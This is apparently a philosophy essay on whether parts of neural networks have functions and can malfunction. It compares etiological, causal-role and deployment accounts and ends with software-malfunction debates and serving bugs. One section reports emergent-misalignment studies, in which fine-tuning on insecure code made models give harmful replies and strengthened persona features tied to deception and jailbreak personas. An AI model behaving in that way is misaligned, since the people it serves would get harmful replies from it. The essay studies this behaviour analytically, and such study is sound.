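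Coelho Mollo and Millière are stricter about CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. They find no obvious way for it to have acquired functions about the world, even though it was exposed to photographs. The horse feature may face the same objection. Its network learned to clean up noisy images, and the loss measured how far each restored picture differed from the original. Recognising horses mattered only because it helped the network restore the pictures. But Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model trained on lists of game moves could acquire a function of predicting legal moves, because learning the rules is the most efficient way to predict the next token. Learning what horses look like may likewise be an efficient way to restore pictures of them, or to match them with captions. If the argument works for game rules, it is hard to see why it would not also work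 for the appearance of animals.

### By-products and later training

Some responses in a network do nothing that explains why they are there. Suppose a feature that helps a network recognise zebras also responds weakly to fences, because both have stripes, and later layers do not use the weak responses. A probe could use them to detect fences, but training never adjusted anything because of the information about fences, just as v = 0 blocked the adjustment of u in the simple network. Like the thumping of the heart, the response to fences has no function, so losing it would not be a malfunction.

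This is a warning about how to apply the etiological account more than an objection to it. A researcher who finds a feature in a finished model doesn't yet know whether it has a function. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark, 2023) reports a complaint from critics of historical theories that the relevant history is often unknown. That history is easier to study in networks than in animals, because developers can save the weights at many points in training and test what a feature was contributing at each of them. Outsiders who have only the finished weights lack this evidence.

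Later training can also change what a part is for. Natural selection once favoured the forelimbs of the penguin's ancestors because they allowed flight, but flight is not the function of a penguin's flippers. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed that recent selection determines function. Suppose pretraining kept a feature that responds to insults because it helped to predict the angry replies that often follow. Fine-tuning, a later stage of training on selected tasks, then rewarded calm replies to the same insults, and the later layers came to use the feature to produce them. If the feature now contributes to an angry reply, it is doing what pretraining kept it for, but on the recent-selection view it is failing at its function, because fine-tuning kept it for producing calm replies.

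The recent-selection view works less well for features that fine-tuning does not affect. In the simple network, the gradient for v was zero at 0.8 because training would have reversed any move away from that value. But if the fine-tuning data include no pictures that make the horse feature fire, the gradient is zero at every value of v, and training does nothing to maintain the feature. Natural selection can also stop acting on a trait when the trait no longer varies, and Schwartz suggested that the trait then keeps its function if it is still useful. By the same reasoning, the horse feature would keep its function through a stage of training without horses, as long as removing it would make the model worse at recognising them. Nobody has a principled way to decide how many past updates count as recent.

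People may use a deployed model in ways that its training never rewarded. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* therefore argues that the functions fixed by training may not be the ones interpretability researchers care about. It proposes deployment functions, which depend on what people design, deploy or use a system for.

### An identical network with no past

If a random number generator happened to produce the same weights as a trained image model, the two networks would give the same output for every input. On an etiological account, though, only the trained network would have parts with functions, so if both had a damaged horse feature, the feature would be malfunctioning only in the trained network.

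Philosophers know this problem from Swampman, an imaginary creature that comes into existence by chance as an atom-for-atom copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson. Hundertmark calls it the scariest threat to historical theories. The problem doesn't affect ordinary copies of a model, because the original training explains the weights in a downloaded file, just as the hearts of a newborn animal's ancestors explain its heart. A random match is also extremely unlikely, since even a small network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 possible settings.

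If malfunction depends on history, two identical networks can differ in whether they contain one. Some people will reject the view for that reason, but other coincidences suggest that history does matter. A reader of the LessWrong dialogue imagined a novelist whose invented murder happens to match a real one in every detail. The novel isn't about the real murder, because the match is an accident.

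Hundertmark examines two theories on which Swampman would have functions even though he has no past. On Timothy Schroeder's theory, a part has the function of doing whatever some process regulates it to do, as when the body keeps its temperature steady. On this theory, a state represents horses only if the system that produces it is disposed to change it when there is no horse. On Bence Nanay's theory, a part has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness.

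Both theories depend on what a system would do, so they depend on which conditions we consider. If the actual conditions count, Schroeder's theory has trouble with an animal in complete darkness. The animal's visual system can't correct its states there, so those states would represent nothing and could not be wrong. Similarly, the horse feature might lose its meaning in the dark field, which is where we wanted to know whether it was mistaken.

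If we ask instead what the system would do in standard conditions, we have to decide which conditions are standard. Hundertmark argues that the most plausible answer appeals to design or past selection, which makes function depend on history again. Nanay's theory also ends up depending on history if we apply it to networks and replace fitness with lower loss. A part of the random network would have the function of doing whatever would lower the loss, but the loss depends on which pictures we choose. The obvious choice is the training set, which the random network never had.

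### Horse or horse-like outline?

A part's history may also not determine which of several functions it has. *Making AI Intelligible* mentions Jerry Fodor's complaint that functions leave open what a state represents. This is the disjunction problem again, applied to a feature's history instead of its present responses.

Suppose first that the training set included dark cows. In the simple network, one in ten of the pictures that made the feature fire showed an animal other than a horse. Suppose these were all dark cows. Without them, v would have reached 1 instead of 0.8. The feature survived because it fired at horses and despite firing at cows, so here the training history supports "horse" over "horse or cow at night".

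The training set may not have contained any dark cows. A reader of the dialogue made this point about a part of the human brain that responds to horses. If none of a person's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, nothing selected against responding to one. The response to this cow is a side effect of a useful disposition, as is the response to any particular new horse. The reader suggested that future selection might settle whether the response to the cow was a malfunction. It was one if a friend points out the cow's horns and the brain stops making the mistake. But a deployed model with fixed weights may never be trained again, and under this proposal, whether its feature is malfunctioning today could depend on whether the developers decide to retrain it next year.

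"Horse-like outline" is harder to exclude, because it fits the history even when the training set contains dark cows. The feature worked by responding to outlines, and it was useful because the outlines usually belonged to horses. Philosophers disagree about a similar case in toads and frogs. As Goldstein and Levinstein report, Neander thinks that certain states in a toad's visual system represent small, dark, moving things, because those states respond to such things and this helped toads catch flies. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* gives a frog's brain activity as a standard example of a state that represents flies. When the animal snaps at a small dark pellet that someone has thrown, its state is correct if it represents small, dark, moving things but false if it represents flies.

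How later layers use the feature gives some reason to prefer "horse" to "outline". Suppose that when the feature fires, the later layers add a mane and a long tail to the restored picture. In training, this reduced the loss when the original showed a horse and increased it when the original showed a cow with a similar outline. On Shea's account, the successes that strengthened this behaviour depended on horses. Someone who follows Neander and asks what the feature itself responded to can still reasonably answer "outline". The two would disagree about whether the dark cow produced an error, even though they agree about what happened in training and about every weight in the network.

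### Judging by predictions instead

Perhaps we can identify errors without settling any of this, if we accept the dialogue reader's proposal that a horse response to a cow is mistaken exactly when it leads to bad predictions. "Horse" and "horse or cow at night" then differ in what they lead the observer to expect. If an observer expects brown fur and black-and-white patches with equal probability, its state means something like "horse or cow at night", and it has made no mistake.

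A researcher can test this in a network by raising the horse feature and observing what the model draws. If the model adds a mane and a tail to the cow, the prediction is wrong, and comparing it with a clear photograph will confirm this. The test doesn't require knowing how the feature arose, and the random network can be wrong in the same way as the trained one. The criterion also covers mistakes about things that never mattered to anyone's survival, such as the difference between stars and comets, which was the reader's example.

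The reader also objected that a purpose is a relation between a thing and whatever optimised it, not a property of the thing alone. A defender of etiological functions can agree, because on that account a part has its function only in relation to a particular history. This is why pretraining and fine-tuning can give the same feature different functions.

The prediction-based criterion is most useful for models whose outputs are predictions, because we can compare the outputs with what happens. It is less clear how to apply it to a chatbot after RLHF. When the chatbot writes an apology or a poem, it isn't predicting anything that could turn out false. We could look for predictions among its internal states, but we would need to know what those states represent, which is what the criterion was supposed to tell us. We also can't tell from a bad prediction alone which part of the network is at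 fault. The horse feature may have responded correctly to an outline, and the later layers may have added the mane in error.

Suppose, finally, that a faulty weight update stops the horse feature from firing. The model now makes bad predictions about pictures of horses. Another model also makes bad predictions about them because it was trained only on pictures of birds and never had a horse feature. The two models could make exactly the same predictions, and the criterion would then not distinguish them, even though only the first has lost something that training had kept for a reason.

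## Can the purposes of designers and users give a part of a network a function?

An engineer may want to know what the horse feature does without caring how training produced it. She can study how the finished model restores photographs and what the feature contributes to the process. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, based a theory of function on explanations of this kind.

Cummins denies that a part's function explains why the part is there. He thinks such explanations work only for things that someone put in place deliberately, like the upright piece of a sundial. Even then, the maker's belief that the piece would cast a useful shadow is what explains its presence. Suppose the "sundial" is a lump of stone that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, and local people have told the time by it for centuries. Casting the shadow is still the stone's function, but nobody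 put it there to do that.

What a function does explain, on his view, is how a larger system manages to do something. An assembly line can make a product because each worker or machine can do one task and the tasks happen in the right order. A worker's function is whichever of his many abilities we have to mention when we explain the line's output. Let A be an explanation that breaks down a system's capacity into the capacities of its parts. Cummins's definition then amounts to this:

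x has the function of doing F in system s, relative to A, if and only if x is able to do F in s, and A adequately explains the capacity of s to do G partly by citing x's ability to do F.

For the horse feature, G might be restoring photographs of horses, and F would be signalling to the later layers that a horse is present. A part can have a function even if the system doesn't depend on it. A person can manage with one kidney, but Cummins points out that each of a healthy person's two kidneys has the function of removing waste from the blood. Similarly, a feature can have a function even when another part of the network carries the same information, so that deleting the feature changes nothing.

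A causal-role account leaves little room for malfunction because it limits a part's functions to what the part "is able to" do. If a faulty update stops the horse feature from firing, the feature no longer has the function of signalling horses, so we can't say it is failing to perform that function. Causal-role functions are also as easy to find in bad behaviour as in good. When we explain the model's capacity to misidentify dark cows as horses, the horse feature's function is to fire at cows.

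The philosophers Dong and Piccinini object in *Rethinking Biological Functions* that a causal-role theory can't separate a neuron's signalling from the heat it gives off. This is a little unfair to Cummins, since on his definition the heat has a function only if it helps to explain some capacity. But his definition doesn't imply that neurons ought to signal.

Cummins mentions a possible source for that "ought" in a footnote. If someone intends a device to prevent accidents, we may say that preventing accidents is its function even though it can't do so. He sets this usage aside because brains and organisms have no designers, and because real and intended functions may differ in systems such as complex computers.

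### Parts that no engineer intended

A designer's intentions can give a function to a part that someone chose. An engineer who puts a sensor in a smoke alarm believes that it will detect smoke, and if it never does, she can say that it failed to do what she put it there for. But nobody chose the horse feature, and according to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque neural networks therefore have no functions derived from intentions. An engineer needs some belief about a part to intend it to do something, and the engineers who train these networks have no such beliefs.

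This allows the network as a whole to have a purpose, since its engineers have beliefs about that. It also seems to allow purposes for parts that researchers have since discovered. If someone finds a feature that responds to threats and connects an alarm to it, she has a belief about the feature and a purpose for it. But most parts of most networks have never been studied or used in this way.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* replies that the purpose of a whole system can extend to parts nobody knows about. A system's deployment function, G, is what people design, deploy or use it to do, such as answering factual questions, even if training rewarded only something else. A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to G by doing F.

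The paper's example is Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have known this, but they wanted concrete that lasted in the sea. The paper argues that the minerals had the function of forming plates because that was how they contributed to what the Romans wanted.

Hurshman's premise can be true even if this reply is right. The Romans had no intentions about plates, just as engineers have none about the horse feature. The disagreement is over whether an intention about the whole, together with how the whole works, is enough to give the part a function.

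### What deployment functions are meant to achieve

The paper sets three requirements for an account of function in AI systems. The account should be normative, meaning that it allows a part to fail, it should explain misrepresentation, and it should fit what interpretability researchers are trying to explain. According to the paper, etiological functions are weak on the third requirement.

The case for normativity starts from the purpose of the whole system. A chatbot for factual questions is supposed to answer them correctly, so a component that fails to make its characteristic contribution is malfunctioning, not just playing a different causal role. But the definition gives a function only to components that contribute. Suppose one batch of Roman concrete contained the right minerals, but they never formed plates. Read literally, the definition implies that forming plates was not their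 function, because they didn't help the concrete that way. To say that they failed, we have to compare them with the same minerals in other batches. The word "characteristic" implies this comparison, which is missing from the definition.

The paper proposes that a component misrepresents if its deployment function is to carry information about something and it fails to do so. Pretraining can reward a model for repeating popular myths. Under this proposal, repeating a myth is still an error if a company deploys the model to answer factual questions, because its answers are then supposed to be true.

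The purpose of the chatbot doesn't determine what each part represents, though. A component might help the chatbot answer questions by tracking common opinion, which is right about most things. Its deployment function could then be to track common opinion, and it would be working correctly when it reproduces the myth. The same difficulty arises in deciding whether a representation means "horse" or "horse-like outline".

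In its argument from explanatory relevance, the paper says that researchers mostly want to predict failures, reduce bad behaviour and build more useful models, so they ask how components contribute to the tasks people use a model for now, whatever roles training gave those components. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) similarly holds that judging whether a network fulfils its purpose requires breaking it into components and understanding what each contributes.

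This description fits someone deciding whether to trust a deployed model, but ordinary interpretability research may not need deployment functions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two approaches. Researchers can divide a network into components and identify each one's role, or they can start with a role and look for a component that fills it. In both cases, a role is roughly a step in the algorithm the network has learned. Cummins's functions are enough for that, because a researcher can identify the steps without deciding what the network ought to do. Researchers also ask historical questions, especially when they want to know which training data to change.

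### Whose purpose counts?

The definition mentions designing, deploying and using a system but doesn't rank them. Suppose a shop deploys a chatbot to sell extended warranties, while customers use it to find out whether they need one. One feature represents how often each product breaks down. It makes the chatbot's advice more accurate, but it also reduces the shop's sales because most of the products are reliable. If a bad update disables the feature, the customers have grounds to say that it is malfunctioning, although nothing has gone wrong relative to the shop's purpose.

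A defender of deployment functions can reply that a malfunction is always relative to a purpose. Cummins says something similar about an assembly line that makes several products, where a worker's ability may matter for one product and be irrelevant to another. I think this reply is coherent as an account of function, but it makes diagnosis harder because an engineer who reports a malfunction has to say whose purpose she means.

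Misuse is a further problem for the definition. If a swindler uses a chatbot to write fraudulent letters, the definition gives the chatbot the function of defrauding people, and gives the features that make its prose sound trustworthy the function of helping it do so. The chatbot then fails at one of its functions when it correctly refuses to write such a letter. Assigning functions to tools used for crime may otherwise be harmless, since a burglar's crowbar can malfunction too.

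We could count only standard uses. Cummins allows that a stone gets the function of sharpening knives if someone standardly uses it for that. But a standard use can be illegitimate. If most of a model's users were swindlers, fraud would be its standard use. We could instead count only the purposes of designers and deployers. Then a good use that customers discovered would not give any part of the network a function, and the account would lose some of its advantage over an account based on training history, which also ignores new uses.

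Purposes can also change quickly, which can create or remove a malfunction while the network's weights stay the same. When the farmer connects the holiday-photograph model to the paddock gate, it starts to matter that the horse feature fires at cows in the dark. If a model with a broken horse feature is instead used at a bird reserve, where nobody needs it to detect horses, the feature no longer counts as malfunctioning.

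Sudden changes like these aren't absurd in themselves. A man becomes an uncle when his sister has a child, with no change in his own body. But a new purpose can make a part unsuitable without making it defective. A butter knife is a poor screwdriver, but it would be odd to call it broken. The horse feature at the gate may also be unsuitable but not defective, so we need a standard for what a sound part of its kind can do, as well as a purpose for the system.

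Causal-role functions are more stable in this respect. Cummins says that if flying stopped helping pigeons to maintain their species, we would still count enabling flight as a function of their wings, as long as the wings worked as wings. The wings keep this function because the birds can still fly, whether or not flying benefits them.

### A part that has never worked

A chatbot might have a feature that recognises requests for help with poisoning someone and makes the chatbot refuse them. If no user has ever made such a request, the feature has contributed nothing since deployment. This case is easy to handle if "contributes" means "would contribute when needed".

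A part that never could have contributed is a harder case. Suppose a company trains 20 networks identically except for their random starting weights. In 19 of them, a horse feature develops and the later layers use it. In the 20th, the weights that might have become a horse feature produce only noise. These weights don't have the causal-role function of detecting horses, because they can't detect any. They also have no deployment function if we read the definition literally.

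Biologists face a similar question about whether a heart that has been defective since birth has the function of pumping blood. Dong and Piccinini defend a goal-contribution account, on which a function is a regular contribution that a type of trait makes to an organism's goals. These goals are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. On this account, a defective heart still has the function of pumping blood because hearts in general contribute to survival by doing so. A part malfunctions if it fails to perform its function at an appropriate rate in an appropriate situation.

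The account doesn't require past selection. If a new mutation lets a bacterium digest a new kind of sugar, the trait has that function immediately, whereas on an etiological account it would have the function only after being selected for. But contributions must be regular. In one of Dong and Piccinini's examples, a headache sends someone to a pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office. The headache saves their life, but saving people from bombs is not a function of headaches. Deployment functions need a similar condition, or a random glitch that once produced a correct answer would have the function of producing it.

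The reference to appropriate situations also prevents some normal changes from being counted as malfunctions. Digestion slows during hard exercise because blood goes to the muscles, and Dong and Piccinini count this as a trade-off between functions. Likewise, when a user asks for a one-word answer, the features that normally add explanations may have no effect on the output, and this is not a malfunction.

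A network has no survival or reproduction for its parts to contribute to, so its goals would have to come from people. Dong and Piccinini extend their account to tools, and for networks the result looks much like deployment functions, except that contributions must also be regular and we judge a part by what other parts of its type do. They also discuss Conley, who explains malfunction as a failure to play the role that similar items play in similar systems.

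Deciding which parts are similar is difficult. We can recognise a heart that doesn't pump by its position and structure, but separately trained networks may represent horses along different directions, and researchers identify a horse feature mainly by its response to horses. The noisy weights in the twentieth network have no such response, so it is hard to say whether they are a failed horse feature or weights that never formed a feature.

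If a part of a network once worked and then stopped, an engineer can compare its damaged weights with a copy saved before the damage. The weights occupy the same place in both versions, so she knows which part to compare. The comparison depends on history, but only on what the part used to do, and she doesn't need to know why training kept it.

### Insecure code and persona features

In some real models, history and purpose seem to support different conclusions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues took language models that had learned to behave as safe, helpful assistants and fine-tuned them on replies containing code with security vulnerabilities. Afterwards the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful replies to general prompts. This effect, where training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour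 in unrelated areas, is called emergent misalignment.

The effect was strongest in GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. It did not appear when the researchers used secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. The models may have learned something about the kind of assistant that would give insecure code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

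In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed an explanation of this kind based on persona features, which are directions in a model's activations that represent kinds of character. They suggested that a model acquires features for malicious characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on harmful examples then amplifies them.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested this on four models whose weights anyone can download. They used sparse autoencoders to compare each model's features before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the personas people use to get round a model's safeguards, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant.

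They then changed individual features directly. This produced misaligned behaviour at rates of up to 62% in models that had been behaving well, and brought the rate in misaligned models back nearly to its original level. Finally, they looked for the origin of these features in a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

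Suppose a fine-tuned model has an overactive villain feature and gives a menacing reply to a question about housework. If pretraining kept the feature because it helped to predict what villains say, its etiological function is to help produce a villain's words where they fit the text. They don't fit a question about housework, so the feature is active in the wrong place. But on the view that recent selection determines function, fine-tuning may have given the feature a new function of helping to produce insecure code. The menacing reply would then be a by-product, since the fine-tuning data consisted of code and neither rewarded nor discouraged menacing replies about housework.

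If a company offers the model as a general assistant, the menacing reply is a failure of the system's deployment function. But the villain feature isn't necessarily the faulty part, since it may still work well when a user wants dialogue for a thriller. If a car horn sounds when nobody presses it, the horn may be fine and the switch faulty. Here the switch corresponds to the weights that used to keep the feature inactive during questions about housework. On the goal-contribution account, we could establish that they are at fault by comparing the model with the original, in which those weights regularly kept the feature inactive during such questions.

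A laboratory might instead keep an identical copy to study misalignment. The copy works well for that purpose, and a polite answer about housework would disappoint the researchers. Describing the causal-role functions of the model's parts does not imply that either copy is failing. It only helps explain how the model can produce menacing replies.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, offer evidence of something more like damage. They propose that harmful fine-tuning degrades the internal representations that a model uses to tell personas apart. Across four model families, the fine-tuned models gave more extreme, all-or-nothing answers and were less consistent when answering the same question under the same persona. In Qwen3-235B, a large open model, activations varied along fewer effective dimensions from one persona prompt to another in the misaligned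 version than in the original or a version with benign fine-tuning, most clearly in the last layers.

The etiological and deployment accounts differ less if the network has lost the ability to distinguish personas, because the loss could count as a malfunction on both. Pretraining plausibly kept those distinctions because they help to predict what different people write, and a general assistant needs them to play a role consistently. Someone who looks only at the most recent training might still deny that the loss is a malfunction.

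The two explanations are compatible, and Costa and Vicente present persona-model collapse as only one aspect of emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues restored good behaviour, which suggests that much of what produces ordinary answers survives fine-tuning. But good answers could return while the distinctions between personas remained blurred. Researchers could test this by turning down the villain feature in a misaligned model and remeasuring how many dimensions its persona representations span. If the number returned to its original level, the representations were probably intact and the overactive feature was masking them. If it stayed low, turning down the feature would have only hidden the damage.

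## Can a model malfunction when it runs exactly as written?

The model that gives menacing replies about housework may be running perfectly. The computer loads the right weights, does the arithmetic correctly and outputs the resulting words. A programmer might therefore say that nothing has malfunctioned and that someone just fine-tuned the model badly.

In *On malfunctioning software* (2014), Floridi, Fresco and Primiero argue that copies of a program cannot malfunction, and that what people call a software malfunction is a design mistake or a hardware fault.

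### Doing too little and doing too much

They say an artefact of any kind has a negative malfunction when it does its job less reliably or less well than we can justifiably expect of things of its type. For example, a car's starter motor with a few missing teeth usually starts the engine but fails when the gap lines up with the flywheel. But a cheap dart gun that often misses is not malfunctioning if it hits as often as other guns of the same make.

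In a positive malfunction, a thing can do its job but also has an unwanted effect. For example, some Olympus film cameras took good pictures but overheated and could burn the person holding them. The paper also calls negative malfunction "dysfunction" and positive malfunction "misfunction". Writers on delusion use "misfunction" differently, to mean that a sound part fails in unusual conditions.

Floridi and colleagues count an unwanted effect as a malfunction only if it could be avoided without extraordinary effort or much loss of usefulness. A car's loud squeal can qualify, since we know that cars can run without one, but a petrol car's pollution doesn't, because no comparable petrol car could avoid it. They accept that we may come to see pollution as a malfunction as clean cars become common.

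One could object that a camera's job is to take pictures without burning anyone, which would make overheating a negative malfunction. They reply that the list of harms to avoid would be endless, and that safety is a constraint on how the camera does its job. This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because its developers may train it to refuse dangerous requests as deliberately as they train it to answer the others. Whether a dangerous answer is a negative or positive malfunction then depends on how we describe the chatbot's job.

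### The design-error argument

In *On malfunctioning software*, a type of software is a compiled program, and a token is one copy of the executable file, such as the Skype file on a particular laptop. A token is not a run of the program. The argument about these copies goes roughly as follows:

1. A copy malfunctions negatively only if it does its job worse than we can justifiably expect of copies of its type.
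2. All copies of a type contain the same instructions, so on sound hardware no copy does the job worse than another.
3. If a copy does worse because of faulty hardware, the fault belongs to the hardware and not to the software.
4. Therefore, no copy can malfunction negatively.

Suppose a programmer wants to multiply two numbers but types a plus sign. Given 3 and 4, the program returns 7 instead of 12. Every copy does the same, because every copy adds correctly. Floridi and colleagues say we should judge the copies against addition, the function they actually have, and hold the programmer responsible for the error. They treat compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, in the same way. A faulty compiler can spoil a correct program, but the fault is then in the compiler's design.

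Similar reasoning rules out positive malfunctions in copies. A copy malfunctions positively only if using it has a bad side effect, the side effect gives us a reason not to use the copy, and normal copies of the same type don't have that effect. If every copy has the side effect, there are no normal copies to compare it with.

Floridi and colleagues allow positive malfunction for types, in a limited sense. Imagine a version of Microsoft Word that restarts whenever a user writes in English, switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text. This version malfunctions as a type if a comparable word processor could do the same job without restarting. The other program need not exist, as long as the specification they would share allows for it. Even so, Floridi and colleagues doubt that this is a genuine malfunction, because the restart comes from a design error. They don't allow negative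 malfunction for types at all, since a type that can't do its job is simply badly designed.

A program can still give bad results when it runs. If a cooling fan stops and the processor overheats, the computer may produce the wrong output. The paper calls this an operational malfunction and attributes it to the physical system.

Fresco and Primiero's *Miscomputation* (2013) counts malfunction as only one type of miscomputation. Other types include misunderstandings between the people who specify a program and those who build it, incomplete designs, and syntax errors. A reply, *Mechanistic miscomputation* (2014), argues that design errors should not count, because a physically sound computing mechanism can't miscompute because of someone else's mistake. On that view, the adding program correctly computes a function that nobody wanted.

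### Complete control and self-containedness

de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reject the design-error argument because it relies on two assumptions about software. Complete control is the assumption that the engineer determines what the machine does by writing the software. Self-containedness is the assumption that the software is a complete unit that fixes the machine's behaviour on its own. They argue that modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault in it reliably, and that many people and processes contribute to creating and running it. Its performance can therefore vary for the worse without a hardware failure or a design error.

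Both sides discuss the December 2007 graphics upgrade to the online game EVE Online. The upgrade deleted boot.ini, a file that Windows uses to start up. In *About the boot.ini issue*, Thorsteinsson (2007), the director of the game's software group, reported that some players' computers could not recover when they next started. Floridi and colleagues call this a design error, because the engineers had used a file name that Windows already used, and every copy of the upgrade had the same fault. As Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025) report in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, De Haas and Houkes assign some of the responsibility to Windows for not refusing the request to delete the file. Buda and colleagues object that this just moves the blame to different software engineers.

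The objection is fair if we want to know whom to blame, but the case also matters for premise 2. Identical copies of the upgrade disabled some computers and not others, so the instructions in the upgrade don't fully explain what happened. A defender could reply that the design error, the deletion, was the same everywhere and only its consequences varied. That reply works for a file name that an engineer could have checked, but less well for programs whose output depends on many other programs, each of which behaves as its own engineers intended.

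The point about complexity is weaker, because a fault that nobody could have found may still be a fault in the design. Its obscurity affects whether the engineer deserves blame, and a design-error theorist could give up the claim about blame while still holding that the fault lies in the design. In a 2026 paper listed on PhilPeople, De Haas still defends the view that a program's function reflects the effect its designer intended.

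### A model without a specification

People don't write a language model's weights by hand, so its design is harder to identify. Buda and colleagues divide a machine-learning system into three components. The training sample is the data, and the training engine is the program that learns from it, with settings such as the loss function and the learning rate. The third component is the learned model, which results from running the engine on the sample.

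Programmers usually start from a functional specification, which states what a program should do, and they can check the code against it. Buda and colleagues argue that a learned model has no specification of its own, because its behaviour emerges from examples during training. To train a network to recognise horses, for instance, a developer supplies pictures of horses rather than a definition of one. They conclude that we should assess a learned model together with the training sample and engine that produced it.

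Errors in the sample or the engine then count as design errors of the whole system. Such an error may be a "mistake", which is an inconsistency, such as contradictory labels in the data or a loss function in the engine that doesn't suit the network's output layer. An error may instead be a "failure", which is an omission, such as missing data or forgetting to set the engine's number of examples per update.

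The learned model can have errors of two other kinds. A prediction error is a mismatch between its output and the truth. Buda and colleagues write the truth as

Y = F(X) + ε,

where X is the input, F is the function that the model is supposed to learn, and ε is random noise from factors that the input doesn't record. Training yields only an approximation of F, and even a perfect copy of F would sometimes be wrong because of ε. If a horse and a cow looked exactly alike in two dark photographs, no classifier could label both correctly from the pixels. Some prediction errors are therefore unavoidable, and it would be odd to treat each of them as evidence of a defect.

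A model makes a justification error when it relies on the wrong reasons, even if its answer is right. In a well-known example, a classifier learned to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, because the training pictures often showed wolves in snow. It could label a wolf correctly and still be as unreliable as the stuck thermometer in the 20 °C room.

The main example in Buda and colleagues' paper is a system that classifies faces as male or female by their gendered traits. Suppose it is given a photograph of a man with feminine traits. If it labels him female, it does what its designers described but makes a false prediction. The label "male" would be true, but the training data hardly justify it. Buda and colleagues say that either answer can count as a miscomputation, because "male" departs from the training sample and "female" reflects a gap between the real world and the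 sample, which may have contained only men with masculine traits. An engineer who hears that the system has miscomputed therefore has to ask what the standard was. If it was the real world, she should collect more varied photographs, but if it was the sample, correcting the miscomputation would make the system wrong about this man.

### Standards set by users

To deal with competing standards, Buda and colleagues add an account based on what designers, end users and others involved with a system require of it. They define three more kinds of error.

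A pragmatic miscomputation occurs when an artefact allows an unconventional use that its specification explicitly forbids. In 2000, a retired Japanese man, Tatsuo Horiuchi, began painting with Excel's drawing tools. This use was unforeseen, but it wasn't a pragmatic miscomputation because nobody had forbidden it, and Excel's developers later encouraged it. In the same year, Onel de Guzman used a macro, a small program inside a document or message, to spread the ILOVEYOU virus, and the software's makers later blocked macros from the internet by default. On a strict reading of the definition, the first infections were not pragmatic miscomputations, because the specification didn't yet forbid them.

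An implementation miscomputation occurs when part of the system, such as the training sample or the learned model, implements the designer's intentions badly, as judged against the facts or an ideal, unbiased distribution of outcomes. An instruction miscomputation occurs when the output conflicts with what the end user asked for or knows. When Buda and colleagues asked Microsoft's Bing Image Creator for "A person holding a knife", it produced cartoon characters holding wooden spoons. Adding "in the kitchen" to the request produced realistic images of people with knives. They suspect that automatic safeguards against violent or biased pictures caused the first result. If so, the image model may have been able to draw the knife all along.

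These definitions cover more than malfunction. If a company forbids fraud and its model translates a swindler's letter anyway, that is a pragmatic miscomputation, even though every part of the model translates accurately. The definition also requires a specification. The learned model lacks one, so the company has to supply it, for instance in its rules of use. Manganini (2025), in *Bias and Miscomputation*, goes further and defines a system's correctness as the convergence of its users' requirements. This definition doesn't clearly settle whether the warranty chatbot is correct, because its owner and customers want opposite things from it.

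### Sound weights and bad output

A weights file is a list of numbers on a disk, and it does nothing until other software loads it into a computer's memory. That software, the serving system, passes the user's prompt through the network and chooses each token of the reply from the probabilities the network assigns. The result is a running copy of the model, and a company may have many such copies of the same file on different kinds of chip.

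The copies in the design-error argument correspond to copies of the weights file, so even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that a running copy can't malfunction. Running copies of the same weights can behave differently when their serving systems differ, which lets us compare a bad copy with normal ones. Premise 2 says we can't make that comparison with copies of a program.

In September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documented three such faults in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Users had been complaining for weeks that the models' answers were getting worse.

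The first fault was in the system that decided where to send each request. It sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of the service with a much longer input limit. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests, but a later change in how the company balanced traffic raised the figure to 16% in the worst hour. The servers themselves may have been working properly for their intended job.

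The second was a configuration error on servers that used TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. A setting meant to speed up the service occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. Some people who wrote in English got replies with stray Thai or Chinese characters, and some got code with obvious syntax errors.

The third involved a compiler. To choose a token, a serving system often picks from only the k most probable candidates. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find these candidates, and a change to its code exposed a hidden bug in the TPU compiler that sometimes made the method return the wrong candidates. Suppose the network gives the correct answer, "Paris", a probability of 0.90, "Lyon" 0.04 and "France" 0.03, and k is 2. The system should choose between "Paris" and "Lyon", but if the method misses "Paris", it has to choose between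 "Lyon" and "France". A researcher who probed the network's activations for this prompt would find nothing wrong.

Floridi and colleagues could trace all three faults to someone's error in designing or configuring the serving system. But the running models gave worse answers than the same weights normally give, which fits Floridi and colleagues' own definition of negative malfunction if we apply it to running copies. Accounts that base function on training or on deployment also count these faults as malfunctions, because training shaped the weights to work with a correct choice of tokens, and the company was offering a service that depended on one. Serving faults are therefore the least disputed malfunctions of AI models, though they lie in the system around the network and not in its features.

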